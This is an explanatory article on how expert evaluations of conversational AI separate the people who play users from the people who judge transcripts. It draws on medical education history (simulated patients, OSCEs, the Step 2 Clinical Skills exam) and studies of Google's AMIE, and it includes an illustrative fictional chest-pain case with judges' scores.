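# Separating the people who play users from the people who judge in expert evaluations of AI behavior

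## Who plays the user and who judges

In an expert evaluation of a conversational AI system, people with professional training assess how the system treats its users. Many of these evaluations use two groups of people. One group plays users and talks with the system live. The other group, usually better qualified, reads or watches the record afterwards and scores what the system did. Most examples come from medicine, because medical schools have long used actors who play patients when examining students.

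The simulator plays the user in a test conversation and can be a trained actor, a clinician, a lay volunteer or an AI model. The judge scores the system's conduct and can also be a person or a model. The transcript is the saved record of the conversation between the simulator and the system. The simulator works from a scenario pack, a written case that describes who the user is, what the user wants and which facts to reveal when asked. The pack often includes a reference diagnosis or answer key for the judge. The judge works from a rubric, a list of criteria with a rating scale for each.

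Many tests of language models need neither role. A tester sends a question and compares the reply with a known answer. That works for examination questions, but some behavior only appears over several turns. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, which reports tests of Google's experimental medical system AMIE. A competent clinician always finds out where a patient's abdomen hurts, but the timing of the question varies between consultations, so a test of a single reply cannot show that it was never asked. The researchers kept single-turn tests for narrow skills, such as recognizing which hand a patient has raised, and ran whole conversations for the rest.

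Models also tend to do worse as a conversation goes on. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long Chinese dialogues, cites simulations by Laban and colleagues in which performance fell by an average of 39 percent in multi-turn conversation. Figures like that date quickly. *TurnWise* (2026) has a more durable finding, that conversational skill is a separate ability which single-turn tests do not measure.

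A script, with all the user's lines written in advance, takes fewer resources than a live simulator but can miss many failures. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), scripted conversations from existing benchmarks found few or no failures on three tasks, while automated methods that interacted with the target model found them in 45, 19 and 77 percent of cases on average. Those methods were designed to find failures and had a budget of a few thousand queries, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

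The best reason to use a live simulator is to expose omissions. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, wrote 127 psychiatric cases in which the patient withholds the decisive facts until the system asks directly or earns enough trust. Their trained system left out at least one critical question in 60.6 percent of simulated intake interviews. A filter that scans replies for harmful text would pass such a conversation, because the fault is a question the system never asked. To expose it, someone has to play a patient who reveals the missing fact only in response to the right question. Someone also has to judge afterwards whether the conversation was good, because two excellent consultations may have hardly a sentence in common and there is no model answer to compare them with.

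### A chest-pain case from start to finish

The following case is fictional, but it follows the format of a real scenario pack that Nagda and colleagues print in full. Their pack describes a 38-year-old woman with a dull stomach ache. It includes her opening words, facts to disclose if asked (among them two weeks of near-daily ibuprofen), her worries about an ulcer or cancer, instructions on where to point and when to grimace, an answer key with gastritis as the diagnosis, and a 20-point rubric.

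In the fictional pack, the user is a 56-year-old delivery driver who opens the chat by saying he keeps getting a tight feeling in his chest, probably heartburn. If the system asks, he says that it started three weeks ago, comes on when he carries parcels upstairs and fades when he rests, and that his father had a heart attack at 54. He reveals the most important fact, that the tightness lasted twenty minutes last night while he was watching television, only if the system asks whether it ever comes on at rest. Under the pack's instructions, the simulator plays the pain down because the man is afraid of losing his job. The correct diagnosis in the answer key is unstable angina, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart muscle that can precede a heart attack, and the correct advice is to seek emergency care at once.

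An actor learns the pack and starts the chat. The system asks when the tightness began, what sets it off, whether it spreads and whether heart disease runs in the family, and the actor answers each question truthfully. It never asks about pain at rest. It explains in kind, clear language that narrowed arteries can cause pain during exertion, and it advises him to see a doctor this week and to call an ambulance if things get worse. Earlier, when the actor mentioned his job, the system went straight to its next question, and he noticed that he felt less inclined to volunteer anything, which the transcript doesn't show.

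The study team saves the transcript, removes anything that would identify the system, and sends it with the pack and the rubric to three physicians, who each score it alone.

| Criterion | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking (1–5) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 (median) |
| Explanation of the plan (1–5) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 (median) |
| Empathy (1–5) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 (median) |
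| Safe advice on urgency | No | No | Yes | No (majority) |

Judges A and B checked the conversation against the pack, saw that the questioning had not uncovered last night's episode, and marked the history down. Judge C thought the questioning thorough and the warning about an ambulance sufficient. The median of the three history scores is 2, which does not reflect Judge C's dissent; the mean would be 2.7. The pack helps the judges too, because without it they would have to notice from experience alone that a question was missing from an otherwise courteous and sensible consultation.

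Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) combined scores by the same rule in an earlier study of AMIE, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*. Twenty patient-actors worked through 159 scenarios by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a primary care physician. Three specialists from a pool of 33 then scored each consultation with access to the full scenario pack and its answer key.

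### Five ways to staff the two roles

In a split design, one group of people simulates the users and another group, with higher credentials, judges the conversations. The study by Tu and colleagues is the standard example. In a combined design, the person who held the conversation also scores it. Studies often use both designs. Tu and colleagues' study included a small combined evaluation, in which the patient-actors filled in their own questionnaire after each chat, covering matters such as politeness and whether the doctor had put them at ease.

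AI models can take either role. VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, has language models play the users. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes the full version of the test, in which a second model, called an LLM judge, scores the conversations. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of whether the test can be trusted, clinicians rated the conversations. Nagda and colleagues used three arrangements in one project. They paired an AI patient with an LLM judge while building the system, then replaced the AI patient with professional actors for a pilot of 20 scenarios. Physicians replaced the LLM judge only for the main study of 100 scenarios.

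| Design | Before the chat | During the chat | At scoring | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Simulator studies the pack | Simulator experiences the exchange | A more qualified judge has the transcript and rubric, often the answer key, and no memory of the chat | Tu and colleagues, specialist ratings |
| Combined | Simulator studies the pack | Simulator experiences the exchange | The same person scores from memory as well as from the record | Tu and colleagues, patient-actor ratings |
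| AI simulator, human judge | Model receives the case as a prompt | No person takes part | Judge has the transcript and rubric | *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* |
| Human simulator, LLM judge | Simulator studies the pack | Simulator experiences the exchange | Model receives the transcript and rubric | Nagda and colleagues, pilot |
| Fully automated | Model receives the case as a prompt | No person takes part | Another model receives the transcript and rubric | *VERA-MH Concept Paper* |

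The person who plays the user and the person who judges can differ in identity, credential and the information they have, and a study may separate them on one of these without the others. Schmidgall and colleagues had 32 board-certified psychiatrists play the patients and 15 other board-certified psychiatrists score the transcripts. Because both groups held the same credential, this is not a full split design. They wanted psychiatrists to play the patients because deciding, turn by turn, whether the system had done enough to be told a guarded fact took clinical judgment. They wanted different psychiatrists as judges to avoid halo effects, in which a pleasant or irritating conversation tends to influence every later rating.

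Actors' and judges' credentials can also be closer than their job titles suggest. Tu and colleagues describe their patient-actors as lay participants, but the actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners. In Nagda and colleagues' study, the actors were professional performers, and the 20 judges were primary care physicians who had finished residency about 15 years earlier on average.

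Information is the easiest of the three to overlook. A simulator knows the pack and remembers the conversation. A judge has the transcript, and the study team decides whether to add the answer key, a recording, or the name of the system under test. In the chest-pain case, Judge A might well give a higher history score without the pack, despite being the same physician with the same qualifications. If simulators and judges disagree in a study that changed all three things at once, nobody can tell from the scores alone which change caused the disagreement.

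### The PARRY tests

Half a century ago, researchers were already separating live interviewers from transcript readers in tests of PARRY, a program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues built at Stanford to imitate a patient with paranoia. Unlike in a modern medical test, the program played the patient, and the psychiatrists who talked with it acted as themselves.

In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (1971; journal version 1972), Colby, Hilf and colleagues had eight psychiatrists each conduct two interviews by teletype, one with a hospitalized paranoid patient and one with the program. After every reply, the interviewer rated from 0 to 9 how paranoid the reply was and how paranoid the patient seemed overall. The team then mailed transcripts to 105 psychiatrists picked at random from a professional directory, and 33 returned usable ratings. Neither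 group was told that one of the patients was a program, though some interviewers suspected it.

Colby and colleagues added the second group for two reasons. They wanted to know whether eight local colleagues judged paranoia as psychiatrists in general would, and they needed more ratings for their statistics. Neither reason concerned bias or rank; readers and interviewers belonged to the same profession. Three of the eight interviewers gave the program and the patient the same final rating, compared with three of the 33 readers. With only eight interviewers, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so it doesn't show that readers draw sharper distinctions than participants do.

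The better-known result comes from a second experiment, reported in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972). Colby and Hilf told a new set of readers that one of two transcripts came from a computer and asked them to say which. Of 41 psychiatrists, 21 were right, as were 32 of 67 computer scientists, so both groups did about as well as chance. But the readers could not ask questions of their own to test a suspicion, and the psychiatrists who had chosen the questions did not know that a program was involved. Colby and Hilf conceded that their model would fail if judges expert in both fields could conduct the interviews themselves.

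### What divides the designs

Every way of staffing the two roles raises questions about realism. Tu and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025) that their patient actors may have described symptoms with more structure and clinical detail than real patients would. AI simulators have problems too. When clinicians rated how openly VERA-MH's simulated users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the ratings exactly matched the level in the prompt only a minority of the time. A system that does well with actors or simulated users may not do well with real people.

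The interaction context is whatever the person in the conversation knew, felt or noticed that the transcript does not show, such as the driver's reluctance to say more. That reluctance might be valuable evidence about the system, or it might be the sort of passing impression that Schmidgall and colleagues used separate judges to exclude.

Judges also disagree with one another. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as kappa and the intraclass correlation, but Schmidgall and colleagues could not estimate it because they had one judge per transcript. In the first trial of VERA-MH, clinicians agreed most often when rating how well the chatbot detected risk, where their ratings matched on 48 percent of conversations. Their ratings of whether it acted appropriately matched on 36 percent. When experts differ this much, it is unclear whose scores an LLM judge should reproduce.

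All of this is expensive. Tu and colleagues used 159 scenarios, with two consultations per scenario and three specialists scoring each consultation, which required 954 separate scorings on top of the actors' time. An LLM judge could produce that many cheaply, but the one in the same VERA-MH trial gave its top rating, best practice, in 88 percent of its judgments, while clinicians gave it in 46 percent. Researchers who want to use fewer specialist scorings need to know how many they can omit or hand to a model before the result changes.

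## How medical schools use simulated patients

The use of actors and answer keys in the AMIE studies comes from medical education. A simulated patient is someone who has learned to portray a patient. When the portrayal has to be the same for every candidate, as in an examination, the person is called a standardized patient. German medical educators make the same distinction in *Minimum standards and development perspectives for the use of simulated patients*. They avoid the term "patient actor" because they consider it trivializing, though researchers who test AI systems use it freely.

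### Barrows and the first simulated patient

In 1963 Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, taught a model named Rose McWilliams to play a patient for third-year medical students. Her character, Patty Dugger, had multiple sclerosis and could not move her legs. Barrows based the character on a real patient at Los Angeles County Hospital. McWilliams learned to show the real patient's anxiety, as well as abnormal reflexes in both feet, blindness in one eye, and a loss of some kinds of sensation but not others.

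According to UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient*, three experiences led Barrows to the idea of simulated patients. As a chief resident in New York, he worked under a physician who watched every student examine a patient from start to finish, because nobody else was watching them. Later he chose the patients for a neurology board examination, and one of them admitted to punishing a hostile candidate by moving an abnormal reflex from one foot to the other. Then, while filming the neurological examination with an artist's model, he realized that the model could learn to simulate such signs.

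Barrows also gave McWilliams, the first simulated patient, a checklist for recording what each student did. This was an early combined design, because McWilliams both played the patient and recorded at least the factual part of the score. Many colleagues disliked the method. One comment was "Hollywood Invades USC Medical School", and deans around the country complained. Barrows sent every school that complained a copy of a 1964 paper on the method.

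### Harden's circuit of stations

Barrows wanted someone to watch the students, but the problem for examiners was that a candidate's mark depended heavily on luck. From 1916 the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which set a national licensing examination in the United States, tested candidates on real hospital patients. Each candidate had 80 minutes with one patient and 20 minutes with each of two others (Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody, 2021, *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination*). One candidate might get a patient with typhoid and another a patient with an aortic aneurysm. By the late 1950s, studies had found that results depended more on the examiner than on the candidate, and the NBME dropped the bedside examination in 1964.

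One remedy was to keep the long case and adjust for its difficulty. A guide from AMEE, an association of medical educators, describes reducing the "luck of the draw" by asking examiners to record how difficult the case was. Ronald Harden and colleagues in Scotland went further in 1975 with the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move through a circuit of stations, usually spending five to ten minutes at each. They all face the same tasks, and a different examiner at each station marks them against a list of criteria the school has fixed in advance.

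A harsh examiner in an OSCE marks every candidate on that circuit, and affects their marks for only one station. This protects candidates less when a school runs several circuits at once with different examiners. A station with an actor and a physician examiner also separates the person who plays the patient from the person who judges, with the judge sitting in the room. The disadvantage of the format is that it breaks clinical work into separate tasks, so nobody may see a candidate manage one patient from beginning to end.

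OSCEs are now routine. At USC, where McWilliams first played Patty Dugger, the *OSCE Manual* (2022) schedules one after each of seven core clinical rotations.

### Writing the case and training the actor

The fullest account of the preparation concerns Step 2 Clinical Skills, an exam with simulated patients that was part of US medical licensing from 2004 to 2020. Hawkins, Swanson and colleagues, who worked for the two organizations that ran the exam, published this account in *The Introduction of Clinical Skills Assessment into the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2005).

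A committee of clinicians, teachers and licensing officials wrote each case. Its members then held practice consultations, in which the person playing the doctor did not know the case, and used them to correct the script and the checklist. Actors then performed the case in live examinations, at stations that did not count toward anyone's result. Reviewers looked at how the candidates and actors had done and decided whether to keep the case, retrain the actors or change the checklist. The committee also specified who could play the part, based on age, sex, ethnicity, body weight and scars. An appendectomy scar, for example, would ruin a case of suspected appendicitis.

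The most delicate part of a script is deciding what the patient volunteers and what the patient reveals only when asked. In Step 2 Clinical Skills, every candidate who asked the same or a similar question was supposed to get the same information. If the delivery driver with chest pain mentions last night's episode, the decisive fact, to one candidate without being asked, the scores are no longer comparable. Vague questions such as "Anything else?" cause the most trouble, so the actors need to agree beforehand on how much to reveal in response.

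Step 2 Clinical Skills ran at five centers, and its actors had to be consistent from one center to another. All the actors studied the same electronic training materials and took quizzes on them, and their trainers attended the same course in Philadelphia. Before appearing in a scored station, each actor had to complete a minimum number of unscored performances, portraying the case consistently and recording the candidates' actions accurately. Afterwards, staff reviewed live and recorded performances at random and tracked each actor's scoring over time. Actors from several centers also rated the same videos so that statisticians could put the centers on a common scale. Hawkins and colleagues still considered some differences between actors unavoidable and adjusted the scores for them.

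These efforts aimed at consistency, whereas Barrows emphasized realism. He defined a simulated patient as someone whose simulation "cannot be detected by a skilled clinician" (quoted in Association of Standardized Patient Educators, 2014). An actor can be convincing but give different answers on different days, or be consistent but sound rehearsed. The NBME later put more emphasis on realism again. It suggested basing scenarios on real patients and giving actors more freedom within the role, according to *Investigating the Use of Simulated Patient Ratings in Objective Structured Clinical Examinations* (Mahmoud, 2024).

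### The clock and the score sheet

Candidates in Step 2 Clinical Skills had 15 minutes with each patient and 10 more to write a note. An announcement warned them when five minutes remained, and anyone who left the room early could not return. The time limit was part of the test because it forced candidates to decide which questions were worth asking.

Scoring takes two main forms. A checklist breaks the consultation into actions, such as asking whether the pain ever comes on at rest, and the judge marks each as done or not done. In a global rating, the judge gives an overall score for a quality such as empathy, often on a five-point scale. A trained layperson can complete a checklist, and two people who saw the same consultation should mostly agree on it. But a candidate can score well on a checklist by asking every question without listening to the replies. Simulated patients in Riyadh told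 Mahmoud that some students asked about their concerns as if performing for the examiner and didn't wait for an answer. Global ratings can capture that failure, but they risk halo effects.

Schools often combine checklists with global ratings. *Exploring the introduction of entrustment rating scales in an existing objective structured clinical examination* describes a scheme in which a checklist of clinical skills counts for 70 percent of a station's score and global ratings of communication count for 30 percent. The pass mark is 60 percent across all stations, so a student who averaged 80 percent on the checklists and 40 percent on communication would pass with 68 percent. A school that uses a weighting like this makes a value judgment, without much discussion, that good clinical skills can make up for poor communication.

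Schools also differ in who scores students. *Impact of tailored feedback in assessment of communication skills for medical students* describes a 2010 Korean examination in which the simulated patient alone scored the history, the physical examination and communication. In Riyadh, a physician sat silently in each station, and both the physician and the simulated patient scored the student. The simulated patients there were comfortable rating empathy, but one worried about being "conned by a confident student" when rating knowledge.

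That worry is a good reason to have physicians score the medical content. Having a physician sit through every station is awkward, so some schools let the expert watch a recording instead. In *Tracking the evolution of medical students' clinical documentation skills* (2026), an expert scored history-taking, physical examination and the written record, live or from video, and the simulated patient scored communication. The expert's scores made up 80 percent of the marks. Video also lets a second expert check the first one's scores, which is hard to arrange in a small room during a timed station.

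### Step 2 Clinical Skills

The licensing examination divided the scoring on a national scale. Each candidate saw 12 patients over about eight hours, and Hawkins and colleagues expected about 30,000 candidates a year. Candidates had to pass three parts on the same day: communication and interpersonal skills, spoken English, and the Integrated Clinical Encounter, which combined information gathering with the written note.

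The physicians scored the candidates' written notes at a single location without watching the consultations. This kept their training and scoring cheap. Hawkins and colleagues also wanted physicians involved because evaluation by medical experts would add credibility. They regarded the simulated patient as the "expert rater" of communication, since the patient is the person a doctor has to communicate with.

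The organizers of the Step 2 Clinical Skills exam redesigned its scoring in 2012. ECFMG, the commission that certifies foreign medical graduates, announced the redesign in *Changes to the Step 2 Clinical Skills (CS) Examination* (2011). A new communication scale covered five functions, including supporting the patient's emotions, and a new note required candidates to rank up to three diagnoses and give the evidence for each. USMLE's *Step 2 Clinical Skills (CS) Content Description and General Information* (2015), the official booklet for candidates, describes the resulting division of scoring.

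| What the examination tested | Who scored it in 2005 | Who scored it in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | Simulated patient, by checklist | Physician, from the candidate's note |
| Physical examination | Simulated patient, by checklist | Simulated patient, by checklist; physician, from the note |
| Communication | Simulated patient, by rating scale | Simulated patient, by checklist of observable behaviors |
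| Spoken English | Simulated patient, by rating scale | Simulated patient, by global rating |
| Diagnoses and proposed tests | Physician, from the note | Physician, from the note, including the reasons given |

The sources conflict on the first row. *Making the grade* (van Zanten, Boulet and Shiffer, 2022) describes simulated patients as still scoring history-taking in 2018–2020. The booklet was the official guidance, so it is the better authority for 2015, though the rule may have changed again later.

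If the booklet is right, the redesign moved the scoring of history-taking from the simulated patient, who witnesses it, to a physician who reads the candidate's note. The physician can reward reasoning, since a sensible list of diagnoses shows that the candidate understood the patient's answers. But the score also depends on the candidate's own account. In one of the booklet's sample notes, the candidate cites tender lymph nodes under the jaw as evidence of a viral throat infection, but the candidate's record of the physical examination doesn't mention lymph nodes. The patient would know whether the candidate felt their neck, but a physician reading the note cannot tell.

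The examination ended because of the pandemic and older complaints. The organizers suspended it in March 2020 and planned to bring back an improved version, probably online, within 12 to 18 months. On January 26, 2021, USMLE (2021) announced that it would not bring the examination back. In a USMLE (2021) podcast, David Johnson of the Federation of State Medical Boards said that "no one single factor" had led to the decision. He and a colleague mentioned the fee, the travel, unreliable connections and the difficulty of giving all candidates equal access to an online version. Students had been objecting for years, and a 2016 petition gathered over 16,000 signatures.

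There were also doubts about what the examination measured. Tsichlis and colleagues cite two NBME studies that compared its scores with later assessments of hospital residents. Scores for communication and for interpreting data correlated modestly with the later assessments, but scores for gathering data did not correlate with them. Most of the residents had already passed the examination, which narrows the range of scores and weakens any correlation, but the results are still weak support for scoring candidates on a checklist of the questions they asked.

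Tsichlis and colleagues also suggest that the examination worked largely as a test of spoken English, because the English test that replaced it for foreign graduates had similar pass rates. That inference is weak because two tests with similar pass rates can fail different people, and the results that van Zanten and colleagues report are evidence against it. Of 10,344 foreign graduates who took the examination in 2018–2020, 1,838 failed the Integrated Clinical Encounter on their first attempt, compared with 667 who failed spoken English and 452 who failed communication.

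Neither the organizers nor these critics blamed splitting the scoring between patients and physicians, and schools still do it. In *Breast Pain in a Lactating Person*, a teaching case for medical students, the simulated patient rates how well the student listened, and two of the case's authors score the written notes.

### Why exams use many short stations

A student who takes an excellent history from a patient with chest pain may take a poor one from a patient with headaches. Educators call this case specificity, meaning that performance on one case poorly predicts performance on another, even when both require the same skill. This is partly because asking good questions depends on knowing about the disease. A student who doesn't know that chest pain at rest is an alarming sign has no particular reason to ask about it, however good their manner.

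In *Significance of experts' overall ratings for medical student competence in relation to history-taking*, 36 students each took four histories at seven-minute stations. No more than three students failed any one station, and only one student failed more than one. If three students had failed each station and failures at different stations were unrelated, about one student would be expected to fail more than one station by chance. The result is therefore consistent with unrelated failures, though with so few failures a moderate link could easily go unnoticed.

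The remedy is to average over more cases. Reliability is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how closely candidates' total scores would match their totals on a new set of similar stations. If *r* is the average correlation between scores at two stations, the reliability of a total over *n* stations is *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Number of stations | Reliability if *r* = 0.2 | Reliability if *r* = 0.4 |
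|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

These values of *r* are realistic. Mahmoud's physicians scored three groups of students at four stations each, and the reliability of the students' total scores was 0.46, 0.73 and 0.77. By the formula, the average correlations between stations were about 0.18 to 0.45. To reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target for high-stakes examinations, the school would need about 19 stations in the worst case and five in the best. These estimates are rough because the groups had at most 26 students. Each station also had its own physician, so the low correlations reflect differences between examiners as well as between cases.

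Twelve consultations of 15 minutes take three hours. An examiner who spent those three hours watching one candidate with one patient would learn a lot about how that candidate handles one disease.

### What carries over to tests of AI

A research team evaluating an AI system can do most of the same preparation. It can write disclosure rules, try out each case before it counts, and require actors to pass a check before the real conversations begin. Checking is even easier in a text chat, because a colleague can compare the saved transcript with the scenario pack. If the actor playing the delivery driver had mentioned last night's episode without being asked, the team could have discarded the conversation before a judge credited the system with asking about it.

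AI studies can also use many cases, and far more of them than a medical examination can. Tu and colleagues used 159 scenarios, while a licensing candidate saw 12 patients. The reliability formula applies less directly, because it describes how well an examination separates a large number of candidates. When a study compares one AI system with a group of physicians, the narrower question is how much the gap between them would change with a different set of cases. An AI system's performance may also vary across cases in a different way from a medical student's. It may recognize every textbook disease but fail whenever a patient is evasive, in which case adding more kinds of patient would improve the test more than adding more diseases.

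Adjusting scores for case difficulty matters less in AI evaluations than in medical licensing. Step 2 Clinical Skills needed the adjustment because candidates on different days saw different sets of cases, whereas Tu and colleagues could give AMIE and the physicians the same cases. Secrecy is more important for AI evaluations, though. The licensing examination forbade candidates to discuss cases with one another, but scenarios and answer keys that researchers publish can end up in the next model's training data.

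The time limit doesn't work well for testing language models. Fifteen minutes makes a human candidate choose which questions to ask, but a model can write twenty in a few seconds and would get checklist credit for all of them. Limiting the number of turns would restore some of the pressure, as would telling the actor to lose patience. Physical examination isn't possible in a text chat. Over video, an actor can show where it hurts, but the system can't press on the spot.

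Judges of AI conversations have better evidence than the physicians who scored notes for the licensing examination, Step 2 Clinical Skills, because a transcript shows what the system actually asked. But those physicians scored only the medical content. In the chest-pain case, physicians rated empathy from a transcript, whereas in the licensing examination the actor would have rated it. Those actors first had to prove that they could score accurately.

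An actor who fills in a questionnaire after chatting with an AI system may have had no training in scoring at all.

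## The case for separate actors and credentialed judges

Researchers separate actors from judges to get a professional opinion from someone who took no part in the conversation. Tu and colleagues wanted two views of each AMIE consultation, one from the actor and one from "a non-participating professional observer". An actor can report whether the doctor was polite, but a cardiologist should judge whether the doctor should have ordered an ECG.

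One argument for separate judges is that they took no part in the conversation. Someone who helped steer a conversation is partly judging their own work. If the actor playing the delivery driver mentions without being asked that he had chest pain at rest last night, the actor may later credit the system with discovering it. A judge with the transcript can check who raised the subject.

Separating the roles also lets several judges score the same transcript. If three cardiologists each played the patient, they would have three different conversations, and nobody could tell whether their scores differed because of their standards or because of what the system wrote. The study team can also remove names, shuffle the transcripts and conceal which consultation came from the AI before the judges see them.

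Using separate actors saves specialists time, because a specialist who only scores doesn't have to learn a part or be online when the doctor is. Tu and colleagues don't give this reason, but few teams could persuade dozens of specialists to act as well as score.

Some of these advantages are available without separating the actor from the judge. In a text chat, a study team can blind the actor as easily as the judge. It can also let the actor score first and then send the transcript to other people. But only a separate judge sees the conversation for the first time when scoring it and had no part in how it went.

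### The 2025 AMIE study

Google's later studies of AMIE build on the one by Tu and colleagues. Tu and colleagues took 75 of their 159 scenarios from India, 70 from Canada and 14 from the United Kingdom. The scenarios covered cardiology, respiratory medicine, gastroenterology, neurology, urology, obstetrics and gynecology, and general internal medicine. Two laboratories that run OSCEs for medical schools prepared the 20 patient-actors, 10 in India and 10 in Canada.

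For each scenario, the same actor consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order. This design, called a randomized crossover, has the advantage of keeping the case and the actor the same while the doctor changes. The actor ended each chat within 20 minutes and did not know whether it was with AMIE or a physician. AMIE and the physicians had instructions not to reveal whether they were human.

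After each chat, the actor answered 26 questions, some from a form that British doctors use to collect patient feedback. AMIE or the physician wrote a ranked list of three to ten possible diagnoses and recommended tests, treatments and follow-up.

Three specialists then scored the consultation on 32 items, using the transcript, the scenario pack and the doctor's answers after the chat. Tu and colleagues matched the specialists to the case, so Canadian lung specialists scored a Canadian lung case. The same three scored both AMIE and the physician, in random order. They were more specialized than the physicians they judged but had spent less time in practice after residency, a median of five years compared with seven.

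| Who scored | Items | AMIE significantly better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 32 | 30 | Appropriate advice on escalating care; absence of invented facts |
| Patient-actors | 26 | 25 | Acknowledging mistakes |

AMIE also named the correct diagnosis more often than the physicians did. The specialists checked whether the correct diagnosis, or something close to it, appeared first on each list, in the top two, and so on up to the top ten, and AMIE led at every cutoff. The physicians listed only 5.4 diagnoses on average, which put them at a disadvantage at the higher cutoffs, but that can't explain why AMIE did better on the first diagnosis.

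One exception is advice on escalating care, which covers decisions such as whether to send the delivery driver to an emergency department. The specialists found no clear advantage for AMIE there. The actors' one exception was how a doctor responded to a mistake that came up in the chat. It is less informative because there were only 46 cases to compare.

Actors and specialists therefore agreed on the overall winner. Their agreement is weak evidence that the specialists were unnecessary, because the actors didn't score the diagnoses or treatment plans. The gap was also so consistent that most judges would probably have noticed it. A better test would compare two systems of similar quality, where the choice of judge might change the result.

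Tu and colleagues list several limits of their study. Physicians rarely consult by live text chat, and those in the study had only two practice sessions. Few of the scenarios involved a patient with no new disease, though much of primary care is ruling disease out. In the ten scenarios they wrote mainly to test this, AMIE still scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study excluded psychiatry, pediatrics and intensive care. The actors also weren't ill, and a person in pain might feel differently about the same doctor. Tu and colleagues think this matters more for questions about the patient's state of mind, such as feeling at ease, than for questions about the doctor's politeness.

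### Blinding and writing style

The specialists did not know which consultation came from AMIE, but they could probably guess. In their supplement, Tu and colleagues concede that AMIE's style differed notably from the physicians', which limited the blinding. They print two chats about the same patient, a 45-year-old woman who had chest pain two hours earlier. The physician sends short messages with typos, such as "hyigh blood pressure". AMIE thanks the patient for her answers, puts some words in capitals and explains its reasoning at length. Each specialist scored both consultations for a case, so they could compare the two styles directly.

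A specialist who correctly guessed which consultation was the AI's might score it more harshly or more generously as a result. Tu and colleagues could have asked the specialists afterwards which consultation they thought was the AI's, much as Colby and Hilf asked their readers about PARRY, but they report no such check.

Style can also influence a judge who never wonders whether a reply came from AMIE or a physician. AMIE's replies were better organized and much longer than the physicians'. Tu and colleagues suggest that an observer might take this as a sign that the doctor had spent more time on the patient.

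Another of their analyses casts doubt on the history-taking scores. According to an automated grader, AMIE diagnosed the patients about as well from the physicians' transcripts as from its own conversations. The physicians' questions had apparently drawn out about as much useful information as AMIE's. The actors had also written a similar number of words to the physicians as to AMIE. Yet the specialists scored AMIE higher on every history-taking item.

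The specialists may have rewarded thoroughness that made no difference to the diagnosis, such as a fuller family history. A halo effect is also possible, because they could see each doctor's diagnoses and the answer key when they scored the history, and a correct diagnosis may have made the earlier questions look better. Judges who took no part in the chat can't be swayed by having enjoyed it, but they can still form a favorable impression from reading it.

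A study team could reduce the problem by collecting the history scores before it shows the judges any diagnoses. It could also give the judges both histories as plain summaries in the same format. Summaries would not work for scoring empathy or clarity, because the doctor's way of writing is part of what the judges score.

### One actor for three visits

A single consultation is a poor test of how well a doctor manages treatment, because the doctor never learns whether the treatment worked. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, extended the design to 100 scenarios of three visits each. Symptoms change between visits, test results arrive, and some patients do not tell the whole truth. The researchers used 21 actors, 21 primary care physicians and 10 specialist judges. They used only text, partly because blinding the actors and judges would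 have been much harder with voice or video.

The same actor played the patient in all six conversations for a scenario, three with AMIE and three with one physician. If a different actor had come to the second visit, a change in the patient's manner could have looked like a change in the illness, and neither actor could have said whether the doctor remembered them. But the same actor goes through the whole story twice and may tell it more fluently the second time. Randomizing the order spreads this effect across AMIE and the physicians.

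The specialists rated AMIE's overall plan appropriate at the first visit in 88 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for the physicians. The difference was not significant at the later visits. AMIE's treatment recommendations were more precise at every visit. At the first visit, 94 percent of them were precise enough, compared with 67 percent of the physicians'. Precision means naming the drug, dose and duration instead of just recommending an antibiotic.

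The specialists also scored ten features of the doctors' reasoning about treatment, and the actors scored seven of them. Across these comparisons, the median result was a tie in 50 percent of cases, a preference for AMIE in 42 percent and a preference for the physician in 8 percent. Actors and specialists again leaned the same way, this time on many of the same features. Palepu and colleagues conclude that AMIE's plans were no worse than the physicians' overall, and that its recommendations were more precise and closer to clinical guidelines.

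The answer key may have favored AMIE. The key followed British clinical guidelines, and both AMIE and the physicians could consult a library of 627 guideline documents. But Palepu and colleagues note that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do, so a judge who compares every plan with a guideline may mark down a sensible exception, though the study team did ask each doctor to explain any deliberate departure.

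The specialists saw all three visits at once, although they scored each one separately. This helped them follow the whole course of the illness, but they also scored the first visit knowing what had happened at the third. A reasonable early decision can look careless once the outcome is known. Scoring each visit before opening the next would avoid that.

The visits were also unrealistically close together, taking place about two days apart even when they were weeks apart in the story. Palepu and colleagues think this probably helped the physicians, who had less time to forget the patient.

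### Adding a supervising physician

Medical regulations generally require a licensed professional to take responsibility for a diagnosis. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of AMIE supervised by a physician. It asks the patient questions but must not give any diagnosis or advice specific to them. Afterwards it writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient. The supervising physician reads and edits both, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

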